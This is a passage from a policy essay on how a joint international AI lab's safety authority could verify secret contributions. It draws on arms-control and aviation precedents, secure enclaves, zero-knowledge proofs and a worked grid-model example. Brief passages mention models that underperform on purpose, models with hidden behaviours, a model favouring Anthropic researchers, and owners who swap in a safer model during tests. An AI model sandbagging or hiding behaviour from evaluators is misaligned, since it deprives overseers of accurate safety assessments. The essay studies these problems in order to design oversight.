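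The partner studies the answers and sends a team to check them. Team members need suitable security clearances and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They list any safety goals the authority does not meet and decide whether they can tolerate the gaps. If they are satisfied, the partner issues a certificate of recognition. A separate arrangement sets out which approvals the partner will accept, and for which aircraft. The two authorities should review the arrangement about every four years, and the recognized authority must report major changes, such as losing many of its qualified staff.

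The visitors learn how the other authority makes decisions, but they don't need to see any aircraft's design. The flight-control computer could stay sealed. Its own country's authority would read and certify the code, and the partners would rely on that work.

However, a good procedure can produce a bad certificate. The visit follows a process meant to take three or four days, and the team does not judge whether a certificate rests on the right technical standard, which would take months. Britain's Military Aviation Authority says in its *Manual of Military Airworthiness Recognition* that recognition covers another authority's processes and does not validate its results. It wrote the manual partly because British project teams had misunderstood this when they asked for recognition. The full British process can take a year, and even then the authority may itself check a company that designs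 or maintains the aircraft.

A partner that accepts a certificate also accepts the risk. Under the MAWA Forum's guide, the recognized authority takes on no liability when someone else uses its approvals.

Recognition makes sense between competent authorities with long experience of similar aircraft. It is less convincing if an authority's own government badly wants a part accepted, since visitors can learn in a short visit who appoints the inspectors but not how they behave under pressure. Partners in an AI lab would also have only a short record by which to judge one another's inspectors, because the first government institutes for testing advanced AI date from 2023.

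### Managed access at a chemical site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors go to the suspected site. The site might be a weapons factory, a laboratory with lawful military secrets, or a company with a valuable process.

The rules are in Part X of the convention's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Only specially designated inspectors may take part. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Before and during the visit, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may also limit chemical analysis to showing whether substances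 on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present.

In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Suppose it covers a tank because the tank's shape would reveal a manufacturing process, and the inspectors want to know whether the tank contains nerve agent. The host could uncover one valve and let them take a sample while keeping the rest of the tank covered.

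The host can also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter and keep them out of the rest. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors pick five at random, they have a 25% chance of entering the only one that contains forbidden equipment. If four buildings contain it, the chance of entering at least one of them is 72%. Random selection therefore works much better against a large operation than a small one.

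An instrument that reports only listed substances protects the host's commercial chemistry, but it can miss an unlisted weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Members added them the following year.

It is hard to say how well managed access would work against a host determined to hide something. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so the evidence comes from exercises and routine inspections, in which the host usually wants to cooperate. Members may have held back because they feared retaliation or expected to find nothing, or because the threat of inspection already deterred cheating.

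The time limits would work badly for inspecting an AI lab. Chemical production can leave traces in pipes and soil that are hard to clean up in four and a half days, but a lab could delete a dataset or copy a model to another country in that time. A software inspector would need records made before the inspection began and a way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

### Counting fuel that inspectors may not see

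Under the AUKUS partnership, the United States and Britain plan to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The reactors will run on highly enriched uranium, which could also be used to make a bomb. Australia has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has to verify that it keeps this promise.

The agency normally accounts for nuclear material by checking a state's records against measurements, and it uses seals and cameras between visits. In The Strategist's *Ensuring the right safeguards are in place for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines*, John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, gave two reasons why this will not work for a submarine. The United States and Britain do not want inspectors to learn how the fuel and reactor are designed, and the usual schedule would require an inspection every three months, when the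 submarine could be at sea.

The AUKUS partners' agreement forbids them to disclose secret information about naval reactors, even to the IAEA. In *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025), an American official said this was consistent with Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement. That article allows special arrangements for military uses such as submarine propulsion, and rules out giving the agency "classified knowledge of the military activity". But the partners' agreement also obliges the United States and Britain to ensure that Australia gives the IAEA the other information and access it needs. Neither country may transfer any nuclear material until Australia and the agency have a satisfactory arrangement.

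James Casterton, a former chair of the group that advises the IAEA on safeguards, writes in a chapter of Kwong and Dalton's *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026) that the agency might have to accept a nominal figure for the amount of uranium and confirm by some other means that fuel is present. Seals and remote cameras are very unlikely on a submarine in service, but inspectors could visit it in port or dry dock. Casterton warns governments not to classify information just to avoid verification.

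Australia will receive the submarine's nuclear fuel in welded power units that should last for the life of the vessel. To remove the fuel, workers would have to cut through a hull built to withstand enormous pressure, according to the European Leadership Network's *The non-proliferation considerations of nuclear-powered submarines*. The job would be hard to hide and would leave the submarine unable to operate. The fuel would also need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and inspectors can look for processing plants elsewhere in Australia without learning anything about the reactor.

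So the IAEA could confirm that the fuel was still in place without learning its exact quantity or design. But a detector that only confirms the presence of uranium would give the same result if part of the fuel were missing, so the agency would have to rely on the welds, the hull and its other inspections to rule that out. These checks would not show that the reactor was safe to operate, which is a matter for Australia's new naval nuclear safety regulator.

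Australia and the IAEA had still not agreed on an arrangement by September 2026. They had held further talks in Australia in March, and the IAEA was already visiting relevant sites and taking environmental samples, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026). They had also been discussing how to design the submarine facilities to make them easier to inspect (the mission's *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). On 10 September, Britain said on behalf of the AUKUS partners that the arrangement would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors once Australia and the agency had agreed on it (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The Board took up the Australian program again on 18 November, according to the Australian mission's list of statements, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*.

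The confidentiality of the negotiations has caused a second dispute. China wants other IAEA members to help decide how Article 14 should work, while the AUKUS partners reply that every state has the right to negotiate its safeguards privately with the agency. Tariq Rauf argues more broadly in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (2026) that the submarine programs of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit serious weaknesses in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the IAEA's system for verifying it. The partners have an interest in describing the talks as going well, but the lack of an agreement so far is not strong evidence of failure, because Australia does not expect its first submarine until the early 2030s. A better test will be whether the IAEA's Board can judge the finished arrangement without seeing the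 secrets it protects.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear disarmament requires a more exact measurement. If a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors need to know that it has not handed over 100 dummies. But an ordinary X-ray or neutron image could show the inspectors how to build a warhead.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true, in this case that two objects are the same, without revealing anything else.

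The inspectors first need a reference warhead they believe is real. They place it between a neutron beam and a set of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the shape and materials in their path. Those numbers would reveal the design, so the host hides them by loading each detector with some counts beforehand.

Suppose 620 neutrons should reach one detector. The host preloads it with 1,000 − 620 = 380 counts, without telling the inspectors. If an identical warhead then goes in front of the beam, the detector reads 380 + 620 = 1,000. Another detector might start with 150 counts, receive 850, and also read 1,000. A matching warhead produces the same number at every detector, so the inspectors see a blank picture.

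If the host presents a fake that lets 770 neutrons through, the detector would read 1,150. The host could avoid that reading by preloading a second detector with only 230 counts and using it for the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose which detector goes with which object.

| Object | Preload | Neutrons received | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
| Fake, with the honest preload | 380 | 770 | 1,150 |
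| Fake, with a preload made for it | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |
| Reference warhead, with the fake's preload | 230 | 620 | 850 |

If the inspectors happen to put each detector where the host hoped they would, both read 1,000 and the fraud succeeds. If they swap the detectors, the readings are 850 and 1,150. The host has a 50% chance of going undetected once, but only about a 3% chance of going undetected five times in a row.

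Real readings would vary a little because neutrons arrive at random. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32. If the preload were always exactly 380, only the beam's count, which averages 620, would vary, by about √620, or 25. Inspectors who repeated the measurement often enough could work out the hidden 620 from this smaller variation. The host prevents this by letting the preload vary at random in the same way, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever is in front of the beam.

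The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a working version, which they described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used small cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead, and compared different arrangements of the cubes with a reference arrangement. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, so neither side had to trust the other's electronics, which might have been secretly programmed to record the secret or fake the result.

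When the arrangement matched the reference, the preload and the new bubbles added up to the count the beam produced with nothing in its path. Significantly different arrangements gave the wrong total. The experiment showed that the principle works with real neutrons and detectors, but metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead. Fast neutrons also pass through different types of uranium in much the same way, so inspectors would need a further measurement to detect a swap of weapons-grade uranium for ordinary uranium.

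The method protects an honest host less well if the host is careless. If the host miscalculates a preload, the inspectors will see how far the reading is from the expected total, and they may learn something about the object. They must also never find out the preload, because they could subtract it from 1,000 to recover the secret.

A match shows only that an object is the same as the reference. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves from missiles in service, since a country would be reluctant to rely on dummies for its defense. Even a match with a genuine warhead does not show whether either one is safe to handle. If the first sealed flight-control computer had a dangerous fault, every copy with the same fault would pass a perfect comparison.

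AI developers have a much easier way to establish a model's identity. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint (a hash) from a file of model weights. If the lab later produces a file with the same fingerprint, that file is practically certain to be the version the safety authority tested. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint completely. But the fingerprint cannot show whether the change was trivial or dangerous, or whether the original was safe.

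### Testing an AI model where its owner keeps it

Someone has to run a model to learn more than its identity. In the simplest arrangement, testers bring their questions and tools to the owner's premises, run the model on a computer the owner provides, and take home their results. The weights stay on the premises. Depending on what the owner allows, the testers may also examine the model's internal activity or train a copy to see whether it has an ability that didn't appear in the tests.

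The visitors may remember what they saw, as staff on loan to ITER might. The owner can also learn from the visit if the computer records the testers' questions. The owner could then train its next model to answer them well, and a state that had brought a secret cyber test would have revealed part of it. The testers also need to check that the computer contains the right model, which they can do by calculating the fingerprint with software they trust.

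Remote evaluation requires no travel. In its basic form, testers send questions to a model over a network and receive its answers. They learn how the model behaves but don't see its weights or training data. The owner still sees the questions and could secretly send them to a safer model.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has used a more elaborate version for questions about private data and algorithms. An outside researcher gets fake data in the same format as the real data and writes a program that works on it. The owner reads the program and, if its result would not reveal too much, runs it on the real data. The researcher receives only the approved result. Beers and Toner describe the system in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) and report that researchers used it to study how social media companies recommend content.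 That project grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist material online.

Answers that each reveal little can together reveal a lot. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The owner therefore has to consider all the questions together, and may refuse one that would be harmless on its own. This protects the secret, but a tester may run out of permitted questions just when they need them to follow up an unexpected result.

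### Running the test in a secure enclave

Remote evaluation works poorly when both sides have secrets. A state may refuse to give its model to the testers, and the testers may refuse to give their questions to the state. A secure enclave lets both sides put their secrets into the same computer without revealing them to each other.

The two sides first agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint. The program might load a model, ask it 1,000 questions, grade the answers and report the score. When the computer starts the program in the enclave, the chip measures the loaded program and signs a statement containing the fingerprint. The manufacturer built the signing key into the chip, so each side can check that the statement came from a genuine chip, a check called remote attestation.

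If the fingerprint is right, the model's owner sends the encrypted weights and the testers send the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them. It runs the test, releases the score to both sides and deletes the rest, so the testers cannot copy the model and the owner cannot train on the questions.

Beers and Toner also describe a pilot of this kind by OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. It used a small public model and harmless questions in place of real secrets. The pilot showed that two parties could run an evaluation this way, but not that a government would trust an enclave with a dangerous weapons test or that a company would put its best model in one.

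Speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that the protection built into Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, reduced the amount of work the chip could do by 4 to 8% when running language models, and by less on larger jobs. A test that normally took 100 hours would therefore take about 104 to 109. The largest models run on many chips at once, so the enclave would have to protect the connections between them too. Somebody also has to write the testing program and persuade both sides that it does only what they agreed.

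That last task can be difficult, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether it works as intended. If the program accidentally included a secret question in its report, the enclave would still run it and release the question. Each side therefore needs its own experts to read the code before the test, and any later change to the code should change the fingerprint.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of such chips, particularly when they had physical access to the machine, so an enclave makes theft harder but not impossible. States would also have to trust the manufacturer that holds the signing keys. A lab of close allies might accept an American manufacturer, but a lab that included both the United States and China would probably have trouble finding one that every member trusted.

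The score can mislead even if the enclave works perfectly. The owner might submit a different model from the one it plans to use, so the program should also report the fingerprint of the weights. The model might also do badly on purpose. The team that tried to identify models hiding their abilities found this very hard to detect, even with direct access to the models.

### Proving a computation with mathematics

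Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chip. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about them but prevents the owner from replacing them later. When a tester sends a question, the owner runs the model and returns the answer with a proof of this claim:

there is a set of weights w that matches the commitment, and f(w, x) = y

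where x is the question, y is the answer, and f is the calculation that the model performs. The tester can check the proof without knowing w. If the owner secretly used another model, it would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

This would stop a state from answering a safety authority's questions with a well-behaved model while using another one for its real work, provided the authority could confirm that the real work used the committed weights. An ordinary proof of this kind keeps the model secret, but the model's owner has to see the questions to answer them, so the method suits public questions better than secret ones.

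Producing a proof is also slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in less than 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it was easy to send. But a model has to run many times to write a long answer, and at 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 runs would keep the same equipment busy for more than ten days. Proof systems have been getting faster. Chen, Tang and Kang reported in *ZKTorch* (2025) that their system could produce proofs up to six times as fast as an earlier general-purpose one.

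A joint lab might care more about a proof of training, which could confirm that a member had used the dataset it declared. This is far harder because the proof has to cover every training step. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with ten million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the network was more than a thousand times smaller than the language model in *zkLLM*. Better methods may change this, but for now an enclave that records which data it used is more practical.

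Even a valid proof that a model had explained how to make a poison would not settle whether the model was too dangerous to release.

### Questions fixed in advance and questions that arise later

The methods that reveal least need the most preparation. Both sides have to agree on a reference and on how much variation to accept before the neutron beam is switched on, and an enclave needs a finished program. These methods therefore suit questions that people can write down in advance, including several that a joint lab would face. Nobody has yet used the methods in such a lab, so the table applies them by inference.

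| Question | Suitable method | What it would leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version we tested? | Compare fingerprints of the weights | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Does the model pass a secret weapons test? | An enclave | Dangers that the test does not cover |
| Did the declared model give this answer? | A cryptographic proof | Whether the model would behave differently elsewhere |
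| Did training use the dataset we searched? | An enclave that records its inputs | Whether the search missed something |
| Why did the model behave strangely yesterday? | Investigators with direct access | Possibly nothing, but they may learn much of the design |

An accident investigator usually starts without knowing the right question. At Oak Ridge, a measurement designed to check one room would have missed the uranium that Feynman found behind the wall. Similarly, the AI agent discovered a model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers after the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. A fixed list of questions would have included that clue only if its writer already suspected the favouritism.

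The two sides could make an enclave more flexible by loading an AI investigator instead of a list of questions. The investigator would choose its own questions, read the model's answers and report only its conclusion. It could follow unexpected clues while the owner's secrets stayed inside. But the authority would have to trust the investigator's judgement. In the tests on models with hidden behaviours, one tool often made models confess to faults they did not have. If the investigator reported a hidden objective based on such a confession, the owner would contest it, and the authority could not settle the dispute without opening the transcript.

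Opening it might reveal little, or it might reveal the training method the owner most wanted to protect. The two sides could agree beforehand that a warning would let a few named people read the relevant part. That would protect most secrets when nothing was wrong, but it would give a state with a troubling model a reason to dispute what counts as a warning.

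## Access rules for the safety authority of a joint AI lab

Before contributing anything, the members of a joint AI lab could agree in its charter on who may open the transcript when an owner disputes an AI investigator's warning.

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain a full procedure for giving a joint lab's safety authority access to what members contribute. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) proposes that mid-sized economies build advanced AI together. Sweden might supply low-carbon power and researchers, while other members supply computing or specialized data. The paper argues that members would gain influence over training and testing, but it sets no rules for what a safety body could see of a member's data. Petropoulos and colleagues would protect sensitive technology through tiers of membership. They also want two independent expert boards to guide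 the lab, while member countries keep ultimate control.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually explore accepting one another's results. This is sensible advice for governments that test finished models, but it doesn't address who may look inside a closed component.

These rules are inferred from precedents, mainly ITER, military aircraft programs and the oversight of intelligence services. No lab has tried them, and all the numbers in the example are invented.

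### Two components that are dangerous together

Five states, A to E, want their joint lab to build a model that helps engineers keep power grids running. State A offers 20 years of secret fault reports from its own grid as training data. The reports describe how particular control devices failed, so an enemy could use them to find the grid's weak points.

State B offers a secret training method. It gives a model practice tasks in a simulated network and rewards the model for reaching a goal through a long series of actions. B's military developed the method for cyber operations and does not want its partners to learn how it creates the tasks.

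Neither component is very dangerous alone. A model trained only on A's reports can describe a fault but can't carry out a long operation, while one trained only with B's method can carry out long operations but knows little about grid equipment. A model trained with both might be able to cut off a city's electricity. An authority that examined each component separately could therefore approve them both. Segrè had a similar problem at Oak Ridge, where he noticed the boxes in one room but missed those behind the wall.

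### Agreeing on the evidence before contributing

Each state would first sign an evidence agreement with the safety authority, listing what the state claims about its component, the evidence for each claim, and where and how the authority may examine that evidence. ITER's contractors similarly have to declare their trade secrets before they start work. Germany learned the value of early agreement from the Euro Hawk drone program, where it had spent most of the money before it knew which documents it could get.

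A agrees to let the authority run a search program over A's whole dataset, on a computer in A's territory. B agrees to hand over its scoring rules and a sample of practice tasks, but not the program that creates the tasks. Both agree that the authority may train small models with their components inside an enclave, and that named inspectors may read the transcripts if a test gives a worrying result. The authority records a fingerprint of each component so that nobody can replace it later unnoticed.

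The agreement should also describe what each component would let a model do. Otherwise, the authority would have little idea which combinations to test.

A state that dislikes the terms can still withdraw its component at this stage. No part of the component has been added to the model yet, so the lab has nothing to undo.

### Safety review as a need to know

Under the charter, judging whether a component is safe would count as a task that gives the authority's inspectors a need to know. The owner would keep most of its originator control. It could classify the component and forbid its release to any partner, but could not use that control to withhold the agreed evidence from the authority.

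This dispute has already arisen in intelligence oversight. Intelligence services' version of originator control is the "third party rule", under which a service that receives a foreign secret may not pass it on without the sender's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that services also use the rule to keep overseers from seeing anything about international cooperation, and argues that the rule should not act as "a foreign veto". The German government once refused to give information to a parliamentary inquiry, citing assurances it had given the United States.

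The German Federal Constitutional Court addressed that refusal in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), on the country's foreign intelligence service. The court required independent overseers with access to all the service's documents, to information about its software, and to its premises at any time. It also held that the third party rule must not obstruct them.

The court noted that there is no general definition of a third party, and that who counts as one depends on how a state organizes its oversight and what it agrees with its partners. Germany therefore had to create overseers who would keep strict secrecy and stay outside parliament's political channels. It also had to change its agreements with foreign services so that these overseers no longer counted as third parties. Assurances it had already given remained binding. A lab would likewise do better to write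 the exception for safety into its charter before it receives any secrets than to negotiate one afterwards.

The US Department of Defense has a similar rule for its internal overseers. A directive described in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* gives them access "regardless of classification or compartmentalization", including to the most restricted programs.

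Better access for overseers might even help cooperation. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* argues that good oversight makes a service's information more reliable, which makes foreign partners more eager to work with it. This prediction is plausible, but the argument doesn't include figures on how much partners shared before and after a change in the rules.

These precedents show that originator control can give way to review. But the German and American overseers check their own country's agencies, whereas A would have to show its grid reports to citizens of other countries. ITER's clause 4.2.3 is a closer parallel in that respect, although it covers industrial secrets, not military ones.

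### What the authority may do with the evidence

The authority could use the evidence only to judge safety. Its staff could not share the evidence with any partner state, including their own, and would face penalties in their home countries if they did. The authority would tell members whether it had approved a component and on what conditions.

But if the authority forbids the lab to combine A's data with B's method, A can guess that the method is good at turning knowledge of faults into attacks. The authority could limit this by telling members the condition but keeping its reasons in a closed file. Members would then have to trust a decision they could not fully check, which is one reason to let a separate panel read the file.

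### Starting with the least revealing check

The authority first compares fingerprints and reads the declarations, then searches A's data and reads B's scoring rules. It finds no planted documents and no rule that would obviously reward bad behaviour, so both components pass.

Next it trains four small models in an enclave and measures how often each succeeds in attacking a simulated grid. The enclave releases only the scores.

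| Training | Without B's method | With B's method |
|---|---|---|
| Without A's data | 2% | 5% |
| With A's data | 4% | 60% |

A's data alone adds 2 percentage points to the baseline score of 2%, and B's method alone adds 3. If the effects simply added up, the model with both would score 7%. It scores 60%, so the other 53 points come from the combination.

This test is practical for two components but requires many more small models as components are added. A lab with ten components would need 56 models to cover the cases with no components, each one alone and every pair, and another 120 to cover every group of three. The authority would therefore have to use the descriptions in the evidence agreements to choose the most likely dangers to test for. Some dangers may appear only in large models, so the authority should also repeat the most important tests on copies saved during the main training.

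The score alone does not show what caused it, so two inspectors, from states C and D, now read the transcripts. They see extracts from A's fault reports and some of B's practice tasks, and notice that the model relies heavily on reports about one type of control device. A removes those reports, and the score falls to 40%, which is still far too high.

The inspectors suspect that some of B's practice tasks reward the model for damaging equipment, so they ask to see the program that creates the tasks. The evidence agreement did not cover that program, and B refuses on national security grounds.

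The lab may not train its main model on the combination until the question is settled. This is a hold point like the one that stopped ITER's assembly, and it is up to the suppliers to show that the combination is safe.

### When a state invokes national security

B would have to say in writing what it was withholding, but not why the item was secret. It would then have 30 days to offer substitute evidence, and the authority would have 14 days to accept or reject it. If the authority rejected it, a small panel would decide within another 30 days, so the whole dispute would take at most 74 days. The exact time limits matter less than having them, since B could otherwise stall indefinitely. If B missed its deadline, the authority would proceed as if B had offered nothing.

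B offers to remove every task that rewards damage and let the authority repeat the test. The score falls to 8%, close to what the separate effects would produce. But the authority cannot see which tasks B removed, so it also gives the model a little training on attacks, and the score rises to 30%. The model has lost the tendency to attack grids but can easily relearn it. The authority rejects the evidence as too weak to justify approving unrestricted use, and the dispute goes to the panel.

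The German court's judgment offers a model for such a panel. It called for a court-like body whose members take no instructions, serve long fixed terms, work full-time and can draw on technical expertise. The body may exclude the public and the people affected from its hearings where secrecy requires it. In a joint lab, every member state would clear and accept the panellists before any dispute began, so B could not later object to them just because it expected to lose.

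The panel would decide only whether the evidence was good enough for the proposed use, and could not order B to hand over the program. Few governments would let foreigners overrule them about their own military secrets, but many already accept that a regulator can stop them from operating a reactor or an aircraft.

In this case the panel allows B's method but restricts access to the grid model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led lab that could give members access to a finished model either by answering their questions from a central site or by sending the weights to a licensed body in each country. The panel allows only the first for the grid model, because anyone with the weights could retrain it for attacks. If B had offered no evidence, the panel would have barred its method from any model trained on grid data, though B could still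 have contributed the method to other projects.

| Step | The authority sees | State A learns | State B learns | States C, D and E learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence agreements | Descriptions of both components | Its own terms | Its own terms | That both agreements exist |
| Separate checks | Search results, B's scoring rules and sample tasks | Its data passed | Its method passed | Both passed |
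| Combined test | Four scores | Training is on hold | Training is on hold | Training is on hold |
| Reading transcripts | Extracts from A's reports and B's tasks | Which reports to remove | What the inspectors want to see next | Nothing new |
| Dispute | B's substitute evidence, which the panel also sees | That a dispute is open | The objections to its evidence | That a dispute is open |
| Decision | The full reasons | Limits on the model | Limits on the model, and reasons concerning its method | Limits on the model |

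A's government never sees B's tasks, and B's government never sees A's fault reports. The two inspectors see parts of both, so they must not tell their governments anything the table doesn't allow those governments to see.

### Who should do the inspecting

Staff from the contributing state are the easiest to admit because they already have clearances and understand the material. An engineer from A's grid would know whether a strange entry in a fault report recorded sabotage or a routine test. But A's government probably appointed that engineer and wants the lab to accept its data. If only A's staff checked the data, the other members would in effect be relying on A's certificate.

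Staff from other states have less reason to overlook a fault, but they may take what they learn back to their own states. They may also misread unfamiliar records and raise false alarms.

A mixed team is probably best, if the contributing state cannot control its conclusion. For A's data, an engineer from A could explain the records and correct factual errors, while inspectors from C and D wrote the finding. A's engineer could attach an objection to the finding but could not block it. An engineer from B would have the same role for B's method. Neither engineer would attend when the inspectors discussed the combination of data and method, since each would then learn the other state's secret.

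The lab should choose inspectors from states that have little use for the secret. If E's companies sell grid software, inspectors from E should not review A's fault reports. Barring inspectors from working for a competing program for a few years would also help, though it would discourage some of the best specialists from taking the job. In a small lab of technically advanced states, there may be nobody who is both competent and disinterested.

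### Paying for leaks

If a lab with five equal members funded compensation the way ITER does, an injured state would pay a fifth of its own compensation. A better charter would exempt that state from contributing and charge a larger share to the state whose employee leaked the secret.

The parties should also fix the sum in advance, because a state that had to prove the value of its secret after a leak might have to reveal even more about it. With a fixed sum, a state might exaggerate the value when it joins. The lab could discourage this by charging each state a premium in proportion to the sum it names.

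Compensation can change a state's decision. In the earlier model, a closed component was worth 80 to its owner and a leak cost 300. If inspection creates a 10% chance of a leak, the component is worth only 80 − 30 = 50. Suppose the authority can trace half of all leaks to its own staff and pays 200 for each one it traces. The expected loss is then

0.1 × (300 − 0.5 × 200) = 20

and the component is worth 60. A state that could get 55 by staying out would contribute only with compensation.

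Compensation is a better remedy for leaked commercial secrets than for leaked military ones. After a leak, A could use the money to replace some of the control devices in its grid, but the money would not help if an attack came before the repairs. Leaks are also hard to trace, since a spy might have copied the reports in A's own offices.

### How export law could empty the right

A's government might support the inspection while its export office refuses to license the transfer. If a lab copied ITER's exemption for export law, any member could block access this way, even if the lab's rules granted a broad right to it.

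Events in June 2026 showed how quickly this could happen. On the 12th, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specific details of the security concern, and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

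For a joint lab, the legal reasoning matters even more than the speed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department counted remote use of a model as a controlled release. In advisory opinions since 2009, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. If remote use counts, an inspector in C might need a licence just to send questions to an enclave in A. Inspecting in person might not avoid this problem, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States.

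Mayer Brown called the approach novel, and one of Anthropic's customers challenged it in court. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the government lifted the order on 1 July, 19 days after issuing it. A joint lab could survive a 19-day delay, but its members could not know at the start how long an order would last.

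A state should therefore obtain the export licence before it contributes, and the licence should cover every post in the safety authority so that new inspectors do not need separate licences. Under the charter, a state could still cancel the licence, but this would count as withholding evidence, and the lab would stop using the component at the next hold point. This arrangement would not force any government to break its own law. It would help little if the lab had already trained on the data, because the lab could then only return to an older copy of the model or continue without the evidence.

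### Strong states may refuse

The state with the best AI has the most to lose from inspection and also needs partners less than other states do. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

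Less than three weeks later, the United States reportedly dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) attributes this to the Telegraph, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The British tests were voluntary, so the episode does not show how a government would behave after signing a charter.

The best reply is to offer a strong state an option short of refusal. The United States said it wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners saw the models. A charter could allow for this by giving the contributing state perhaps 30 days to test its component first. That would satisfy a government that wanted time to fix its weaknesses, but not one that wanted to keep an advantage.

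*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that decisions about access to advanced models are moving out of open politics and into national security. If that continues, the objection will remain strong for any lab that includes the United States or China. It is weaker for the mid-sized economies that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey have in mind, because none of them can easily build an advanced model alone.

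### The authority becomes a target for spies

A spy would gain more from an office that holds every member's secrets than from any one member's office. The risk is greater in the two-state example, because a spy who steals both components can build the dangerous model.

Suppose A and B each keep their own evidence, and a spy has a 5% chance of breaking into each place. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing both components is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the authority keeps copies of both in one equally secure archive, the chance is 5%, or 20 times as high. Even if the archive's risk were only 1%, the chance of losing both would be four times as high as with separate storage.

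The authority should therefore keep as little as possible. It can inspect the evidence where the owner stores it, run combined tests in an enclave that deletes its inputs, and take away only the findings. The lab would need strong protection in any case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* requires that its proposed computing cluster resist espionage by states.

Some supporters of a lab shared by rivals would worry less about leaks. The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument that leaks between American and Chinese researchers working together are "a feature", because both countries gain from the exchange of ideas. That may be true of research ideas, but A would gain nothing by revealing the weak points of its grid.

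This objection still partly holds. The authority can avoid keeping an archive, but its inspectors will remember what they read, and a thief could learn which two components to steal from its finding that they are dangerous together.

### States may submit weakened components

A state might avoid the risk of inspection by sending an older method or a dataset with the valuable parts removed. In the compensation example, the full component was worth 60 to its owner. If a weakened version with no secrets in it would earn 65, the state will send that instead. If better security halves the chance of a leak to 5%, the full component is worth

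80 − 0.05 × (300 − 0.5 × 200) = 70

and the state sends the full version. Weakened components are therefore partly a sign that members do not trust the authority to keep secrets. The lab can also give credit according to how much a component improves the model in tests, so that a poor dataset earns little.

Most weakened components would make the lab less successful but no less safe. The fingerprint prevents a state from showing inspectors a harmless version and sending the lab a different one. But weakening a component can remove something that safety depends on. If state A deleted every report of sabotage from its contribution to protect its secrets, the finished model might fail to recognize sabotage. The authority should ask what a state has removed, though it may be unable to check the answer. The objection remains valid mainly as a warning that the lab may end up with second-rate material.

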